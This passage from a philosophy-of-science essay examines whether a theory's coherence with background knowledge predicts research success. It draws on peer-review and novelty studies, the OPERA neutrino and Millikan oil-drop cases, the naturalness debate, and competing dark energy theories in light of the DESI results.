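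Duerr and Fischer would accept this result, since they allow rational people to disagree and think this is healthy when scientists are choosing what to pursue. It also answers Laudan's complaint fairly well, because the evaluators share a method and can explain exactly where they differ. But scientists and funding bodies most need guidance in close cases, and Duerr and Fischer's account gives them less guidance there than in clearer ones.

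A more serious problem is that the exemplars are meant to be outstanding achievements, such as relativity and the modern synthesis, so an evaluator who relies on them fits her weights mainly to successes. If nine out of ten celebrated theories had strong links to neighbouring fields, she might conclude that such links are an excellent sign of promise. But coherence would be useless for telling celebrated theories from forgotten ones if nine out of ten forgotten theories had equally strong links. To find out how much weight coherence deserves, she needs to look at the failures as well.

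## Does fit with established knowledge predict successful research?

Failures are harder to study than successes, because scientists seldom publish them and historians seldom write about them. No large study seems to have scored new theories for coherence and then tracked which ones succeeded. The available studies measure related things, such as reviewers' scores, unusual keywords and citations. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can predict success, at least in basic research.

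### Shaw's equivalence principle

In 2022, the philosopher Jamie Shaw proposed what he calls the equivalence principle, under which people can, as Fischer quotes it, "treat all research proposals as equally viable forerunners of success". If so, a theory's fit with background knowledge is no guide to its prospects, and choosing between projects is a matter of taste. Shaw was extending Feyerabend's worry that nobody can tell how well a theory will do before somebody works on it.

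Shaw thinks the principle holds only for what he calls luxury science, which has no deadline set by practical or moral needs. One of his examples is testing whether black holes give off the radiation Stephen Hawking predicted. Developing a vaccine during a pandemic is urgent science, where he thinks people can make useful predictions.

Shaw's companion paper, *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction* (2022), explains why a prediction's time frame matters. In an example borrowed from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, modern street lamps used atomic theory that Planck, Einstein, Rutherford and Bohr developed between 1900 and 1912. No planner in 1900 could have foreseen this use, which depended on later changes such as the spread of cars. But engineers can reasonably judge whether a cost-effective battery for commercial planes is possible within five years, because they know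 the current technology, the safety rules and the likely market.

Research is urgent in this sense only if there is a moral need for it, the necessary people and equipment are available, and scientists can predictably get the result in time. A deadline alone is not enough, as Shaw illustrates by imagining a president who wants a bomb that harms only foreign spies by next Saturday. The third condition makes urgent science predictable by definition, so the claim that people can predict success over short periods needs separate evidence.

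Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. If physicists build no successor to the Large Hadron Collider, for example, young particle physicists may have no experiment to train on, and the field could lose skills it needs later. A delayed project may also lose its researchers and never happen. Scientists can therefore have purely epistemic reasons to want a result soon.

Fischer is right about the deadlines. They show that physicists need a way to choose between projects, but not that any way of choosing works. He grants that success is harder to predict in basic research because it lacks a clearly defined need, and scientists without one often have to change their plans when they get unexpected results.

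A talk at the AAP (2026) philosophy conference argued that the equivalence principle, taken as advice, "collapses prescriptively into absurdity". A funding body that followed it literally would treat Velikovsky's theory of planetary upheavals as no less promising than the search for the Higgs boson. The principle is more plausible as a claim about proposals that experts already take seriously, and most of the evidence is about such proposals.

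### What reviewers' scores predict

Shaw relies on studies comparing reviewers' scores with later results, such as citations or influence on policy. From his own rough survey of these studies, he concludes that scientists' ability to predict future research falls sharply after about five years.

Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, noted that nobody had yet shown empirically that these scores predict success. Shaw cites a study of 1,492 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute that found no correlation between the grants' scores and their later publications or citations.

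By contrast, a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants by Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that grants with better peer review scores tended to produce more papers, patents and citations. According to Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, this remained true when they compared grants from the same year and review panel whose recipients had similar records.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed Li and Agha's data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, and their findings are compatible with both results. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would rank them correctly about 54 per cent of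 the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

The averages still differed noticeably. Each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, or about 96 fewer for ten points, and the median grant had only about 128. The scores are therefore nearly useless for judging a single grant but could still help an agency that funds thousands. Some of the difference may be spurious, however, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant later grants needed better scores.

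These results only partly support Shaw. Fang and colleagues studied applications that had already beaten most of their competitors, and they accept that reviewers can recognise seriously flawed ones. The results also fit poorly with Shaw's view that prediction works over short periods, because the scores were rather poor predictors even of the number of papers published within five years.

We can also learn little about coherence from these results. Even if coherence does predict success, reviewers' overall scores could easily hide it, because reviewers consider many things besides how well an idea fits background knowledge. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, also report that reviewers of the same work often disagree and often miss major errors in manuscripts.

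### How reviewers treat novel ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how reviewers respond to novelty. They helped an American medical school run a grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases, which attracted 150 short proposals. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

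A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles, and ranked the proposals by this share. After they adjusted for topic, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Novelty lowered scores only for the most novel proposals, and a little more novelty raised the scores of less novel ones.

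A drop of 2.67 points is very large, but without the adjustments it shrinks to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments make the comparison fairer, and adding more of them barely changed the estimate. But they had the necessary information for only the 72 proposals from within the university. All the reviewers of a proposal were judging the same degree of novelty, so more scores per proposal do little to make up for having few proposals. The result depends so much on the adjustments that it needs to be replicated.

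Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that lie beyond what they know. They concede that the novel proposals may have had worse prospects, in which case the low scores were correct. Their experiment can't settle this, because it measured how reviewers rated the proposals and not how the research turned out.

Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, probably because they noticed more problems. How well a theory seems to fit background knowledge may likewise depend on how much of that knowledge the reviewer has.

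New keyword pairs are also a poor sign of incoherence. A proposal to test the lamp hypothesis might be the first to combine "lighting" with "hibernation", and it would then count as novel even though the hypothesis fits physiology very well. A proposal to test the soil hypothesis would combine "soil" with "hibernation", a pair that probably already appears in articles on burrowing animals. It could therefore count as more conventional than the lamp proposal, even though the soil hypothesis is less coherent with background knowledge.

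Reviewers and editors seem to view novelty more favorably in finished papers. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, mostly in biology and physics. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth, and 16.3 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. A manuscript could be both novel and conventional because the researchers measured novelty by the most unusual combinations of journals it cited and conventionality by the typical ones.

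### Conventional and unusual combinations

Brian Uzzi and colleagues had introduced this way of measuring novelty in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), a study of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cite both journals in the same paper with how often they would by chance. The table gives the percentage of each kind of paper that ranked among the most-cited 5 per cent.

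| | Typical combinations highly conventional | Typical combinations less conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Some very unusual combinations | 9.11 | 5.33 |
| No very unusual combinations | 5.82 | 2.05 |

Papers with conventional foundations did better whether or not they also contained something unusual, and papers with both did best. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for someone who thinks new ideas should fit established knowledge. The lamp hypothesis also combines the conventional and the unusual, since it applies well-known physiology to a setting few people have studied.

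But part of the pattern may reflect differences between disciplines and journals rather than how papers combine ideas. In 2014 Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans repeated the analysis with a different database and found that these differences were confounding the results. Scientists in different fields cite different numbers of papers and different mixes of journals.

Even without this problem, citing established work is different from agreeing with it. A paper that contradicts established physiology can cite the same journals as one that relies on it. Copernicus drew heavily on Ptolemy, so the measure might have rated his book as quite conventional.

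The results also depend on how long researchers wait before counting citations. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if the journals had little in common. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be in the top 1 per cent in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more. A funding body or a study of coherence that judged work by its citations after three years would therefore underrate novel work.

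Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans tried to account for the risk that novel projects fail. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), they used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same abstract. They classed a paper as traditional if it returned to known links and innovative if it added a new chemical or link. Most papers were traditional. Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but they estimated that this reward was too small to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

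An invented example shows how much this risk can matter. Suppose scientists start 100 traditional projects and 100 innovative ones. Eighty of the traditional projects lead to a paper, and four of these become highly cited. Only 30 of the innovative projects lead to a paper, and three become highly cited. Among published papers, the innovative ones are twice as likely to be highly cited, at 10 per cent against 5. But a scientist choosing a project would have had a better chance of producing a highly cited paper with a traditional one, at 4 per cent against 3. Studies of published papers alone, including those of Uzzi and Wang, can't reveal this difference.

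### Citations, replications and truth

A false paper can also be highly cited. The mistaken 1954 study of stomach bacteria influenced doctors for decades. If papers that fit established knowledge get more citations, this may only show that scientists like to cite work they already agree with.

Replications provide a better test of truth. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. About 36 per cent of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies. Original findings that the group had rated as more surprising were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24.

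A surprising finding is roughly one that background knowledge made improbable, so this result gives some support to the view that fit is evidence of truth. The support is modest because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Journals may also have accepted surprising findings on weaker evidence, which could explain why those findings were unreliable. And an effect can replicate even if the theory that explains it is wrong. If the village dormice hibernated late every year, this would confirm the delay without showing whether the lamps or the soil caused it.

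### What scientists say they value

In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi looked for theory virtues in what scientists write. He searched publications from nine subjects in JSTOR, a digital library, for words such as "accurate", "simple" and "consistent" within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". He counted "coherent" and "coherence" as consistency. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the publications in each subject that used the word "theory" or "hypothesis".

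| Subject | Consistency near "theory" | Simplicity near "theory" | Consistency near "hypothesis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Psychology | 6 | Less than 6 | 11 |
| Sociology | 3 | Less than 3 | 8 |
| Astronomy | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Scientists didn't mention any of the virtues very often. Even in physics, where simplicity was most popular, it appeared near "theory" in only 19 per cent of the publications that used the word. Mizrahi thinks it would be surprising if virtues guided scientists' choices but seldom appeared in their publications.

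It would be less surprising if scientists used coherence without mentioning it than if they did so with most other virtues. A biologist who rejects a hypothesis because it violates the conservation of energy is unlikely to write a paper about it, and one whose hypothesis respects the law has no reason to say so. Mizrahi's searches may also exaggerate the importance of coherence, because scientists who write that their results are "consistent with the hypothesis" usually mean that the hypothesis fits the new data, not that it fits other accepted theories.

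Surveys can reveal preferences that scientists never put in print. In 2022, Schindler published a survey that asked natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about theory virtues. But respondents may say they value consistency with other theories and still ignore it when judging an exciting idea.

Neither method could show that coherence is a reliable guide. Even if every scientist praised coherence, that would show only that scientists prefer coherent theories. Their preference might come from long experience of what works, as McMullin believed, but it might also come from their training or because coherent theories are easier to publish. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare scientists' judgements of coherence with what later happened to the theories.

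### How to test coherence directly

A direct test would start with new proposals, including those that reviewers would normally reject. Before work began, several scientists would score each proposal's coherence with background knowledge, giving separate scores for its links with established theories in other fields, its conflicts with those theories, and its conflicts with the dominant theory in its own field. The separate scores would let researchers check Šešelja and Straßer's view that conflict with a dominant rival should not count against a young theory. The scientists would also record how much direct evidence each proposal already had.

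The funding body would then choose proposals by lottery. In ordinary peer review, proposals that seem coherent may be more likely to get funded, and funded projects are more likely to succeed, so coherence could appear to predict success even if funding were the only link between them. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some grants by lottery. Shaw favours lotteries mainly because they could be fairer than peer review, and he notes that most current ones include only proposals that reviewers have already sorted. A lottery without this sorting would be better for the test, since it would include more proposals that fit background knowledge badly.

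Other scientists, who had not seen the scores, would judge after five, fifteen and thirty years whether each project's main claims had survived serious tests. They would also record what each project cost and, if it failed, what scientists learned from it, since coherence may affect both.

Even with a lottery, the coherent and incoherent proposals could differ in other ways. The coherent ones might come more often from well-equipped laboratories or have more direct evidence behind them. The researchers would therefore need to compare projects from similar laboratories with similar amounts of initial evidence. If the more coherent projects still succeeded more often, that would be much better evidence that coherence predicts success than citation counts can provide.

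The test would also have to be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of the less coherent projects succeed and 10 per cent of the more coherent ones do. Researchers would need about 435 funded projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 5 and 6 per cent, they would need more than 8,000 in each group, so several funding bodies would probably have to combine their results.

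## When should coherence be overridden?

Nobody has yet run such a test, so scientists have to judge case by case how much a theory's coherence should count. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways a defeasible reason can fail. Suppose a wall looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. If the person who painted it says it is white, her word is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to believe the opposite. If a red lamp is shining on the wall, the lamp is an *undercutting* defeater. The wall would look red under the lamp whatever its colour, but the lamp is no evidence that the wall isn't red.

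Late hibernation in a valley without street lamps would rebut the lamp hypothesis about the dormice. The hypothesis would be undercut if zoologists learned that the bulbs in the old hamster experiments also warmed the cages, and that warmth suppresses melatonin. Its fit with those experiments would then no longer support it, though the zoologists would have learned nothing new about the village. Geologists' evidence rebutted Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, and Perry undercut it by questioning the assumption about conduction.

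Whether a reason has been outweighed or undercut affects what scientists should do next. An outweighed reason still counts and may decide the matter later if the opposing evidence turns out to be weak, while a completely undercut reason no longer counts. When scientists are choosing what to work on, things that aren't evidence can also outweigh coherence, such as a cheap test or a very valuable result.

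### Neutrinos and the electron's charge

In September 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos were travelling faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner. The result differed from the speed of light by six standard deviations, a gap that random error would produce about once in a billion tries.

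Most physicists thought OPERA's measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos was a mistake, because it contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. It also fitted badly with observations of a supernova in 1987. Neutrinos from that explosion reached the Earth about three hours before the light, as expected, since light takes longer to escape from a collapsing star. At OPERA's speed they would have arrived about four years before the light. The supernova objection wasn't decisive, because the supernova's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

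The doubters were right. OPERA's physicists found a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which had made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 billionths of a second too early. A clock that ran slightly fast had hidden part of this error. After they corrected both faults, the neutrinos' speed agreed with the speed of light within the measurement's uncertainty.

The impressive statistics had little bearing on the question because they covered only the errors that the physicists knew about. Suppose someone had put the chance that neutrinos travel this fast at one in a million, and the chance that such an experiment has a hidden fault that would produce this result at one in a thousand. After the announcement, she should still have considered a fault about 1,000 times more likely than neutrinos travelling this fast.

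The evidence for relativity rebutted the claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and the loose cable undercut it. Despite the conflict with relativity, OPERA's team published the measurement and asked others to look for the error, and other experiments at the same laboratory timed neutrinos too. The conflict made the result hard to believe but also more worth checking.

In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value of about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs for the electron's charge, which he obtained by watching charged drops of oil move through air. The value accepted today is about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, or 0.6 per cent higher, and the gap is about three times the uncertainty Millikan stated. His figure for the viscosity of air was too low by about 0.4 per cent. Because the calculated charge depends on the viscosity raised to the power of 1.5, that error lowered his result by about 0.6 per cent.

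Trpin and Justin take the rest of the story from the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that later experimenters looked for reasons why their value might be wrong when it was well above Millikan's, but didn't look so hard when it was close to his. This account is probably too simple, because much of the correction came from a different method. Around 1930, physicists using X-rays and crystals began to get higher values, and some of their colleagues at first suspected that the new method was at fault. New measurements of the viscosity of air in the 1930s explained most of the disagreement.

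But Feynman was right about the danger. Suppose the true value is 0.6 per cent above the accepted one, and measurements scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.6 per cent. If experimenters throw out every result that differs from the accepted value by more than 0.6 per cent, the average of the rest will be only about 0.17 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the error in the accepted value will go undetected, no matter how many measurements they make.

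Physicists had much better grounds for trusting relativity than for trusting Millikan's value. Relativity had passed many kinds of test, and no single weak assumption was common to them all. Millikan's value depended mainly on one method and one figure for viscosity, and anyone who repeated his experiment with the same figure would have repeated his mistake.

### Discarding evidence that doesn't fit

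Trpin and Justin use these two cases to introduce their simulation of scientists who learn about clouds, rain, sprinklers and wet grass. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated scientist receives 100 observations and re-estimates the probabilities. A scientist who protects coherence then finds the most probable state of the world on the new estimates, for example that it is cloudy and raining, the sprinkler is off and the grass is wet. If these claims cohere less well than the claims that made up the most probable state before the new observations, she discards all 100 observations.

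The table shows how much closer to the truth this policy left her than a scientist who used all the evidence. Trpin and Justin measured distance from the truth by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when someone's probabilities match the true ones. Negative numbers mean that discarding evidence left her further from the truth.

| Problem with the data | Initial beliefs off by up to 0.05 | Initial beliefs off by up to 0.4 |
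|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent random errors | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 15 per cent random errors | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 5 per cent random errors | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30 per cent chance of a biased source | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 5 per cent chance of a biased source | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The policy helps against random errors partly because they weaken the links between facts. In the simulated world it rains on 80 per cent of cloudy days. If 30 per cent of the cloud entries and 30 per cent of the rain entries are wrong, it will seem to rain on only about 55 per cent of cloudy days. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help, so a scientist who accepts everything becomes confident of the wrong figure. In this case the drop in coherence does indicate errors in the data.

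A biased source can mislead without this sign. Trpin and Justin imagine a sprinkler factory that plays down how much rain wets the grass. They designed their biased worlds so that the most probable state was less coherent than in the true world, which should have helped the scientists spot the bad data. Even so, discarding evidence left them no closer to the truth. The harm was fairly small, at most 0.14 in these settings, compared with a greatest benefit of 0.59.

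The results fit Millikan's case well. In the simulation, discarding evidence did harm when the new data were good and the scientist's initial beliefs were poor. In Millikan's case, good measurements were likewise judged against a mistaken value. The results fit the neutrino case less well. The loose cable shifted every arrival time in the same direction, so it was a bias, and protecting coherence didn't help against bias in the simulation. The simulated scientists can only accept a batch of data or discard it, whereas OPERA's scientists could inspect the equipment, and coherence gave them a reason to look for a fault.

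Trpin and Justin compare their findings with a view that Sanford Goldberg and Kareem Khalifa defended in 2022. On that view, a scientist's belief can lose its justification if it conflicts with information that her colleagues are entitled to expect her to consider. Incoherence can therefore defeat a belief's justification even if coherence alone justifies nothing. This accounts for the response to OPERA, because anyone who announced in 2011 that relativity was wrong owed other physicists an explanation of all the evidence for it.

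### How supersymmetry and naturalness supported each other

Relativity had a great deal of evidence, whereas the naturalness principle, particle physicists' rule against finely adjusted parameters, had rather little. In *Naturalness and the Forward-Looking Justification of Scientific Principles*, Fischer (2022) shows how badly the Higgs boson seems to break the rule. The square of the boson's mass is about 10⁴ GeV². If the current theory of particles holds up to the energies at which gravity becomes important, that number is the difference between two quantities of about 10³⁸ GeV², which would have to agree to about 33 digits.

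Supersymmetry's partner particles would cancel the large quantities, so naturalness was a reason to work on supersymmetry. Fischer argues that physicists in turn gave naturalness more credit because it had led to such promising theories. He calls this forward-looking justification because it depends on what scientists hope to learn rather than on what they already know.

One objection is that many of these theories agreed with naturalness only because physicists had designed them to. Fischer replies that the attempt might have failed, for instance if every natural theory had contradicted itself or broken a conservation law. Supersymmetry also originated separately from naturalness. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino published an early version in 1974, and physicists connected the two ideas only in the early 1980s. Supersymmetry had other attractions, such as a candidate for dark matter, so the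 two ideas were not supported only by each other.

But neither idea had much evidence of its own. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) concludes that the history behind naturalness gave little empirical justification for relying on it. The principle was also flexible. *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019) describes how physicists reshaped it to suit their goals, and how Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Francesco Giudice used it in 1988 to predict upper limits for the masses of the partner particles. These limits depended on how much fine adjustment a theory may contain. Barbieri and Giudice set the threshold at 10 on their measure, but Fischer (2024) notes in *Guiding principles in physics* that other physicists have proposed different thresholds.

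This sort of support can be strong even when both ideas are improbable, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose a physicist gives naturalness a probability of 0.3 and supersymmetry a probability of 0.2, and thinks that supersymmetry would have a probability of 0.5 if naturalness held. Then naturalness would have a probability of 0.75 if supersymmetry were true. Each idea strongly supports the other, yet their probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.2. Evidence for or against either idea would move both probabilities in the same direction. If experiments ruled out supersymmetry, for example, the probability of naturalness would fall to about 0.19.

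Something like this happened after the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson but no partner particles. In the simplest version of supersymmetry, the boson's measured mass implies that one of the partners is so heavy that the theory needs adjusting to about one part in 10,000. Giudice's statements show how opinion changed. In 2008 he wrote that a failure of naturalness would undermine the approach behind modern particle theories. By 2013 he was saying the principle was "certainly not a necessary condition" for those theories to be consistent, and in 2018 he announced "the dawn of the post-naturalness era".

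In 2022 Fischer explained this change without judging whether physicists had been right to trust naturalness, and he left open how to evaluate such mutual support. In *Scientific Promise*, he returns to the dispute between supporters and critics of this reasoning and concludes that coherence alone doesn't seem to settle it.

That seems right, but it doesn't follow that physicists were wrong to look for the partner particles. They were already building a collider that could test the idea, and a discovery would have been very valuable. The fit with naturalness became a bad reason only when physicists treated it as independent confirmation, or when they kept relaxing the limits to save it.

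### Four explanations of dark energy

Cosmologists now have to choose between several theories, each coherent in some ways and incoherent in others. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were further away than expected, which suggested that the universe's expansion was speeding up. Cosmologists call whatever is causing this dark energy, and on the standard account it makes up about 70 per cent of the energy in the universe.

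Wolf and Duerr (2024), in *Promising Stabs in the Dark*, compare the four main proposals:

- **The cosmological constant.** Empty space has a built-in tendency to expand, and its strength never changes. Einstein's equations for gravity, known as general relativity, have room for a constant of this kind.
- **Modified gravity.** Einstein's equations are slightly wrong, and the correct ones produce the acceleration.
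- **Quintessence.** An unknown field fills space and drives the expansion, and its effect can change over time.
- **Inhomogeneous cosmologies.** Matter is less evenly spread than cosmologists assume. Either the lumps affect the average expansion, or our galaxy is in a huge, fairly empty region that expands faster than its surroundings, so that the acceleration is only apparent.

The table summarises their coherence. For modified gravity, Wolf and Duerr focus on *f*(*R*) theories, a much-studied family that replaces one term in Einstein's theory with a function physicists can choose.

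| Proposal | Internal coherence | External coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Good: it belongs naturally in general relativity, though nothing in the theory fixes its value | Poor: its relation to quantum theory is unclear or even contradictory |
| Modified gravity | Mixed: it keeps most of Einstein's principles, but physicists have to tailor the function | Weak: quantum theory suggests corrections to Einstein's equations, but not these in particular |
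| Quintessence | Poor: physicists choose the field's properties to fit, and nothing explains why it doesn't affect ordinary matter | Mixed: the Higgs boson shows that such fields exist, but this one would have to be implausibly light |
| Inhomogeneous cosmologies | Mixed: they need no new entities, but the results depend on arbitrary choices | Poor: large voids conflict with the even glow of radiation left from the early universe |

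The cosmological constant once seemed likely to cohere much better with background knowledge. According to quantum theory, empty space contains fluctuating fields and therefore energy. In the late 1960s the Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich showed that this vacuum energy would have the same mathematical form as the constant. If the two were the same, physicists could calculate the constant's value instead of just measuring it, and would have a strong link between gravity and quantum theory.

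The calculated vacuum energy is too large to account for the cosmological constant, by a factor of roughly 10¹²⁰ on the usual estimate. Supersymmetry seemed likely to help, because the partner particles it predicts would cancel much of the vacuum energy, but nobody has found them. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proved that, under very general conditions, vacuum energy can't produce such a small constant without extreme fine-tuning. Wolf and Duerr think that trying to save the link between vacuum energy and the constant would replace one unexplained number with many contrived assumptions.

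This failure doesn't refute the cosmological constant. Several physicists and philosophers deny that it has to be vacuum energy and treat it as one more constant of nature, like the strength of gravity. On their view, the calculation shows that the proposed link to vacuum energy was wrong. The constant then neither conflicts with quantum theory nor connects to it, and its value is unexplained.

Quintessence also has a naturalness problem. Its field would have to be about 10⁴⁴ times lighter than the Higgs boson, and quantum theory gives no obvious reason why it should stay so light. Wolf and Duerr call this a grave incoherence. But the Higgs boson poses a smaller version of the same puzzle, so a physicist who has lost faith in naturalness since the collider results should also give this objection to quintessence less weight.

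### Why no proposal wins

Wolf and Duerr weigh the proposals' expected benefits against their costs, as the virtue-economic account does, and conclude that none is clearly the most worthy of pursuit. The cosmological constant is the simplest and the easiest to test, but it offers few ideas for new fundamental theories. Modified gravity is a useful toy model that shows how Einstein's theory might fail. Work on inhomogeneous cosmologies lets scientists test the assumption that matter is evenly spread.

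Quintessence takes little effort to study because physicists have long experience with fields of this kind. It may also explain the coincidence that dark energy and matter have similar densities today. Matter thins out as the universe expands but a cosmological constant doesn't, so a constant would need a very precise starting value to produce this similarity. In some quintessence models, the starting density could vary by around 100 orders of magnitude and still lead to the universe we see. Critics reply that the coincidence looks less striking when cosmic history is measured in years, because the densities have been similar for a large part of that time.

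The four proposals aren't equally promising. Wolf and Duerr themselves report that simple void models can't be reconciled with observations of the early universe's radiation, so a cosmologist deciding what to work on would have good reason to avoid them. But she could reasonably choose any of the other three, depending on whether she cared most about simplicity, new theory or an explanation of the coincidence.

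They recommend that some cosmologists test the cosmological constant as severely as possible while others explore unconventional alternatives, partly because these suggest where the standard theory might break down. Both parts of this advice override coherence. The constant fits poorly with quantum theory, but they recommend working on it because the tests will be informative, and they also recommend working on alternatives that fit worse.

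### What DESI has changed

The severe tests have begun to produce interesting results. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies and measures how far apart they tend to be. Pressure waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be one distance apart, now about 500 million light years. Cosmologists use this distance as a ruler to work out how fast the universe expanded at different times.

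They describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, *w* is always exactly −1. To look for change, they usually fit the formula

$$w = w_0 + w_a(1 - a)$$

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to its size today. A cosmological constant requires *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0.

DESI's first results, in 2024, differed from constant dark energy by about three standard deviations (3σ). The second release, in March 2025, used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from three years of observation. Combined with data on the cosmic microwave background and supernovae, it favoured changing over constant dark energy by 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue. The 4.2σ combination gave *w*₀ of about −0.75 and *w*ₐ of about −0.86, which would mean that dark energy is weakening today.

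Later work has not settled the question. The Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its supernovae, which reduced the 4.2σ result to about 3.2σ. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) grouped DESI's galaxies in three ways and found a significance between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. In September 2026, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reported further evidence of change in dark energy from a new catalogue. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either.

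Some experts are already persuaded that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" of this (Schilling, 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). In 2025 a team at Yonsei University made the more radical suggestion that the expansion isn't accelerating at all, but *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) rejects this.

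*Beyond j=1* (2026) warns that the various 3σ and 4σ results are not independent, so we can't simply add them up. Most of them use the same DESI measurements and the same observations of radiation from the early universe, and the supernova catalogues overlap. A calibration error in shared data could affect them all, much as a single viscosity value affected every oil-drop experiment. A hidden fault can produce an even larger discrepancy, as it did in OPERA's 6σ result.

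Cosmologists have less reason to distrust DESI, however, than physicists had to distrust OPERA. Relativity had passed precise tests of many kinds. Earlier observations agreed with a cosmological constant, but they only loosely limited slow changes in dark energy, and no well-tested theory rules out such changes. The conflict with the standard theory is therefore only a weak reason to doubt the new results. Their main weaknesses are their modest statistical strength and their dependence on combined data.

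If the change is real, it rules out a cosmological constant as the full explanation, but it doesn't establish quintessence. With the values above, *w* would have been about −1.18 when the universe was half its present size, and a simple quintessence field can never have *w* below −1. The formula may exaggerate how low *w* went, so some quintessence models could still be right. Even then, Wolf and Duerr point out, a great many versions would fit the same measurements. For now, the results are a good reason to work more on theories of changing dark energy, but not to accept any one of them.

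### Checking a claim of fit

Before giving weight to a theory's fit with a background claim, scientists can ask what else would have gone wrong if that claim were false. If neutrinos could easily travel faster than light, physicists should have seen signs of it in other experiments and in the supernova of 1987. But if the accepted viscosity of air was 0.4 per cent too low, hardly anyone except the people measuring oil drops would have noticed. If an error in a background claim would have gone unnoticed, the claim is a poor reason to reject a new measurement, even if every textbook repeats it.

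Scientists should also ask whether the theory would have fitted just as well if the background knowledge had been different. A cosmological constant allows only *w* = −1, so every measurement of *w* could have counted against it. Physicists can adjust a quintessence field to match almost any history in which *w* stays above −1, so its agreement with the data is weaker support. Adjustable theories can still be worth pursuing for their usefulness rather than their fit, especially if they take few resources to study.

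It is harder to tell whether a theory and its background have any support beyond each other. One way is to list the reasons for the background claim and cross out any that depend on the theory's own promise. For the link between light and melatonin, every reason stays, because physiologists established the link independently of the theory about village dormice. For naturalness, we would cross out the hopes for supersymmetry. A few earlier cases in which the principle held would remain, but the cosmological constant looks like a case in which it fails.

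A theory that fails one of these checks loses only the credit it got from that fit. Supersymmetry, for example, still offers a candidate for dark matter. A theory that passes every check can still be rejected because of direct evidence, or passed over because the money would be better spent elsewhere. When the background claim is in doubt, the best project may be to test that claim. A careful new measurement of the viscosity of air did more to correct the accepted value of the electron's charge than further oil-drop measurements using the old viscosity figure could have done.
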